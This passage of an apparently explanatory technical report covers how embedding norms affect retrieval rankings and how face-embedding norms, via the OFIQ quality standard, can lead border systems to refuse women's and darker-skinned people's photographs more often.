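| Web search, similar to the training data | 57.0 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| BEIR (varied subjects) | 41.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| BRIGHT (searches that need reasoning) | 7.4 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Questions that need several documents | 51.4 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
| BEIR, random starting weights | 24.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 13.4 |

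Normalising only the query lets documents with larger embedding norms rank higher. This raised the score on BRIGHT by 72%, to 12.7, which is still low. It made almost no difference on searches like those in the training data.

The gain depended on the model's earlier training. In Contriever, relevant documents already had longer embeddings than irrelevant ones before Feng and Watanabe trained it further, and the collections with the largest difference tended to gain most from keeping the document norms. When training started from random weights, irrelevant documents got the longer embeddings and normalising both sides worked best. Qwen3, a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters, needed more data. With 82,000 training examples, normalising both sides was among the best choices, but with 503,000, normalising only the document did better on most tests.

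Query norms affect training, even though they can't affect the ranking. They helped Contriever learn better embedding directions. When Feng and Watanabe ranked documents by cosine similarity alone, the model scored 31.6 after training with query norms and 28.4 after training without them.

When a model was trained with cosine similarity, adding the document norms to the ranking made the results worse. This fits the findings on images. The norm that results from training with a cosine loss may reflect how familiar an input is, but a familiar document is not necessarily relevant to a query. The norm can become a sign of relevance only if the training loss uses it.

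In tasks where the two inputs have the same role, norms did not help. On a test of how similar two sentences are, Contriever's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79 when both sides were normalised and 0.78 when neither was. Normalising only one side cut the correlation to about 0.4, because the longer sentence then dominated the score. Feng and Watanabe also trained small versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Training in only one direction, such as finding the image for a caption, gave the right answers longer embeddings but ruined the search in the other direction. The ordinary version, with both sides normalised, found the right match most often in both directions.

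Training on the dot product from the start can also be unstable. *PACE* (2026), which studies joint embeddings of images and text, attributes this to interference between learning lengths and learning directions. Its remedy is to train the directions first, then switch to the dot product with all the network's parameters free to change.

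## Rejecting face images by norm, and whom it affects, 2018–2026

A face recognition system can use a quality score, such as a feature's norm, to give poor pictures less weight when it has several of the same person, or to refuse a picture and ask for another when it has only one. Weighting compares pictures of the same person, but refusal holds everyone to the same threshold, so groups whose pictures tend to score lower are refused more often.

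### Giving poor pictures less weight

When a system averages features without normalising them, those with larger norms already have more influence, as with word vectors, so a clear video frame counts for more than a blurred one.

In their 2018 work on Crystal Loss, Ranjan and colleagues chose the weights explicitly and called the method quality pooling. In place of the norm, they turned the face detector's confidence p, a probability, into a score for each frame:

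l = min( ½ × log( p / (1 − p) ), 7 )

The weight of each frame is then

weight = e^(λl) / (the sum of e^(λl) over all the frames)

With λ = 0, this is a plain average. With λ = 0.3, frames with probabilities of 99% and 60% have scores of 2.30 and 0.20, which give them weights of 65% and 35%.

Ranjan and colleagues tested several values of λ on IJB-C. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs accepted:

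| Pairs of different people wrongly accepted | Plain average | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 65.96 | 67.98 | 61.73 |
| 1 in 1 million | 76.46 | 78.95 | 76.26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86.25 | 88.00 | 86.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91.91 | 92.54 | 91.82 |
| 1 in 100 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 97.54 |

The gains are modest and disappear when λ is too large. The first row is unreliable because IJB-C has about 15.6 million pairs of different people, so one or two of them determine the threshold.

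In quality pooling, lowering every frame's score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged because the common factor cancels, though Ranjan and colleagues don't discuss this. If the scores for one group of people were all too low by the same amount, pooling would still combine their pictures correctly, as long as no score reached the cap of 7.

Their other method, quality attenuation, divides a pair's similarity by 1.1 if the detector's confidence is below 0.75, because two poor pictures of different people can get a high similarity. With one in a million pairs of different people wrongly accepted, it raised the share of same-person pairs accepted from 77.91% to 81.15%. At one in 10,000, it lowered the share from 92.50% to 92.29%. Attenuation makes a match less likely without rejecting the image outright. Because its threshold is fixed, it would affect a group more if the detector's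 confidence were uniformly lower for that group.

### The norm in an official standard

The norm has entered official use through OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), a free program that rates face photographs. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes OFIQ as the reference implementation of the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 on its project page, *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*. The current version of the standard came out in April 2025, according to the *OFIQ* project statement from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases.

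OFIQ gives each photograph an overall score, the unified quality score, and separate scores for faults such as blur, bad lighting or a covered face. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) states that a MagFace network computes the overall score, so this score, which runs from 0 to 100, is presumably the norm of the MagFace feature on a different scale. *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (Merkle, 2025) reports that the overall score ranked first among 52 algorithms in a test by the US standards institute NIST. The test measured how often recognition failed after removing the 5% of images with the lowest scores.

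It is less clear how widely border authorities use OFIQ. In November 2024, Busch's *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* listed its first operational uses as a software kit from eu-LISA and enrolment at German airports for the Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of travellers crossing the Schengen area's external borders. That system started on 12 October 2025. In January 2026, the Biometric Update news article *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reported that eu-LISA planned to make OFIQ available for its own central systems but had not yet integrated it.

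The standard doesn't set a score below which a system should reject a photograph. eu-LISA's *OFIQ* question-and-answer sheet explains that the right threshold depends on the system and the purpose, and that a separate technical report will recommend values.

### How a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in refusals

Suppose a system refuses photographs whose features have a norm below 18. In this invented example, norms average 24 in group A and 22 in group B, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The threshold is two standard deviations below A's average but only one and a third below B's. The system therefore refuses 2.3% of A's photographs and 9.1% of B's. The ratio depends on the threshold:

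| Threshold | Refused in A | Refused in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13% | 0.98% | 7.3 |
| 18 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 4.0 |
| 21 | 15.9% | 36.9% | 2.3 |

A more lenient threshold refuses fewer people in both groups but makes the ratio between them larger.

A second photograph helps only if the cause of the low score changes. If the two scores were independent, the system would refuse both photographs for 0.05% of people in A and 0.8% in B. But if the cause is the lighting at the gate, or the network's poor performance on faces like that person's, the second photograph will probably fail too.

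### Sex: a threefold gap at the border

Gentric (2024), in *OFIQ Evaluation*, measured such a gap on 8 million images of 4 million people. Each person had one live photograph and one from a passport chip, and the passport recorded their sex. When the threshold for the overall score was set to refuse 1% of men, OFIQ refused 2.7% of women, and when it was set to refuse 0.1% of men, OFIQ refused 0.31% of women. The gap was the same for live and passport photographs.

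If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply that the women's average is only about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations below the men's. Gentric works for IDEMIA, which sells biometric systems, and Busch expects OFIQ to replace proprietary quality software, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. But the dataset is very large and the labels come from passports, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance or labelling error. Gentric tested an early version of OFIQ, downloaded in March 2024.

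Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*. They ran OFIQ on four research collections totalling about 32,000 images and saw no clear differences in the distribution of overall scores between men and women, between skin tones, or between people aged 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80.

The two studies may be compatible. Two bell curves 0.4 standard deviations apart overlap by 84%, so plots of them look nearly the same. Refusal depends on the low end of the curve, where a small shift has a large effect. Kabbani and colleagues did not report refusal rates, and some of their samples were small, with only 19 people in one collection and 102 in another.

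### Skin tone and ethnicity

Both studies found a large effect of skin tone on OFIQ's lighting measures, which don't use the norm. Kabbani and colleagues labelled the skin tone of 902 people by hand on a ten-point scale, and also used a third collection that was already labelled. Images of people with darker skin scored lower on average brightness and on dynamic range, the spread between dark and light. On eight sets of about 10,000 images each, Gentric found that thresholds refusing 1% of people with lighter skin could refuse more than 20% of those with darker skin. Software estimated the skin tones in that test, so some labels may be wrong.

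A draft of the standard required that a quality algorithm "should be insensitive to demographic factors such as age, skin-tone or ethnicity". *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye, whose colour varies little between people, instead of on the skin. This would correct the brightness scores but wouldn't change the embedding norm.

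Gentric found no systematic difference in overall score between six countries with mainly Asian populations and seven with mainly white ones, but OFIQ refused women in some of the Asian countries up to four times as often as men in some of the others. There were too few African passports to test.

There is little evidence on the norm itself. Babnik and Štruc (2022) tested it most directly in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, using 20,000 images of 800 people, balanced by sex and by four racial groups. They computed the norm with a MagFace network and recognised the faces with three other networks. They drew a separate error-versus-discard curve for each group, discarding the images with the lowest norms first.

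The table gives the area under each curve, with the failure rate before any discarding set to 1. A value of 1 means that discarding images didn't help on average, and lower is better.

| Recognition network | White | Black | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.430 | 0.564 | 0.523 | 0.518 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.501 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.560 |
| FaceNet | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.529 |

With all three networks, the norm predicted recognition failures best for photographs of white people, so refusing images with low norms improves recognition less for other groups. These figures don't show how often a shared threshold would refuse each group's images, because Babnik and Štruc ranked each group's images separately. They also don't show which group had the lower norms. VGGFace2 and FaceNet were trained on the dataset that the test images came from, so the ArcFace row is the most reliable.

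Differences between men and women were mostly small. For the norm, the largest difference was with ArcFace, where it worked better for women (0.486) than for men (0.549). This is consistent with Gentric's result, because a score can rank women's photographs well and still give them lower values overall.

CR-FIQA, the best method overall, had an even wider gap when used with ArcFace, at 0.376 for white people and 0.527 for Black people. BRISQUE, which measures visible quality, had a narrower gap, but its values were all above 1, so discarding the images with the worst scores made recognition worse for every group.

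### Age, and where the bias comes from

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*, asked whether the people face recognition already works poorly for also get lower quality scores. They tested four scores, none based on the norm, on about 14,000 studio photographs and 26,500 everyday ones.

They first measured recognition errors, with the match threshold set so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people wrongly matched. An ArcFace network failed on 2.55% of same-person pairs for white people, 6.41% for Black people and 6.63% for Asian people. By age, it failed on 18.81% of pairs for children up to two years old and 1.67% for people over 60. They then raised the quality threshold step by step to see which groups' images were removed from the collection.

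All four scores rated young children lower. Ethnicity had a less consistent effect:

- SER-FIQ computes a photograph's feature many times with random parts of the network switched off and gives a high score if the feature hardly changes. It predicted recognition errors best, and as the threshold rose, Black and Asian faces disappeared faster than white ones.
- The method of Best-Rowden and Jain learns from the recognition network's features. It gave Black faces clearly lower scores when it used ArcFace features.
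- FaceQnet, a network trained to predict quality, did the reverse, and the share of Black and Asian faces grew.
- A commercial program changed the shares very little.

Terhörst and colleagues conclude that groups with more recognition errors also get lower quality scores. For ethnicity, only two of the four scores clearly support this.

About 80% of the faces used to train Best-Rowden and Jain's quality score were of Black people, yet it still gave Black faces lower ratings. The ArcFace network that supplied its features was trained on a collection in which more than half of the faces were white. Terhörst and colleagues therefore attribute most of the bias to the recognition network rather than to the data used to train the score.

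### Three reasons for a lower score

Sometimes a group's photographs really are worse. Sirotin (2021), of the Maryland Test Facility, which tests biometric systems for the US government, gives examples. A camera may not capture dark and light skin equally well in the same light, and a camera at a fixed height takes worse pictures of people who are unusually tall or short. In these cases a low norm correctly indicates a poor image, and the solution is better lighting or an adjustable camera.

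Gentric tried to rule out this cause by comparing photographs from airport gates, a seaport, passports, police records and everyday settings, and attributes a gap to the algorithm if it appears in all of them. Such a gap is reasonable evidence against a problem with one camera, but it could still come from differences that are present in every kind of photograph, such as hairstyles or make-up.

The network may also have trained on few people from the group and so recognise them less well. In that case the norm can accurately predict failure even though the photograph is good, and taking another won't help. Ranjan and colleagues examined the 15 highest-scoring false matches on IJB-C and found that most involved people who weren't white. They recommended adding more training images from all ethnic groups.

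Finally, the score can be biased, meaning it is lower for a group than the group's recognition accuracy justifies. Comparing the accuracy of different groups on photographs with the same norm would test for this. If, for example, 5% of group A's pairs failed at a norm of 18 but only 1% of group B's did, the threshold would be too strict for B. None of these studies reports that comparison. Gentric's eight smaller sets come closest, because their images had already led to successful recognition, and OFIQ still rated women and men differently.

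When one network scores image quality and another recognises the face, the quality score can be biased against groups with few images in the first network's training data. OFIQ's MagFace network may give these groups feature vectors with small norms, and so low quality scores, even when the commercial system used for recognition recognises them easily. OFIQ is meant to work with any company's recognition system, so this could happen often.

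### Whether to refuse

The strongest reason to refuse poor photographs is that they cause false matches, in which the system accepts one person as another. Ranjan and colleagues found that attenuating the similarity scores of poor pairs helps when false matches must be very rare. Refusal also makes more sense for a passport photograph than for a live one at a gate. eu-LISA notes that a passport photograph may stay on a document for up to ten years, so a poor one can cause errors at every border crossing.

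The main evidence against rejecting low-scoring images comes from a US Department of Homeland Security study, reported in Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* (2026). The researchers, including Sirotin, tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ rated very low, and filtering by its score did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, taking another photograph took extra time without improving quality much. Busch objected that the size of the dataset and the choice of recognition systems make the study less relevant to OFIQ's intended uses.

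Modern commercial systems may be able to handle most photographs that a 2021 method rates as poor. If so, rejecting those photographs would improve accuracy little and would inconvenience people, women more often than men if Gentric's figures hold.

MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, describes an airport security prototype that automatically checks for a face before taking a picture. It succeeded 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin. The department responsible responded by letting staff take the picture manually.

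Setting a different threshold for each group would even out refusals, but the system would have to know which group a person belongs to. Busch cites a standard on demographic testing that advises against inferring this from the face. The Homeland Security researchers suggest another use for OFIQ, choosing the best of several photographs. Like quality pooling, this compares pictures of the same person, so a lower average score for a group matters much less.

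Merkle, whose company secunet built OFIQ, expects version 2.0 by the end of 2027. His list of possible improvements includes reducing demographic bias, but the only example he gives is the measure for underexposed pictures. Busch's 2026 criteria for choosing algorithms are broader and for the first time include "limited demographic variability", which would also apply to the MagFace score.
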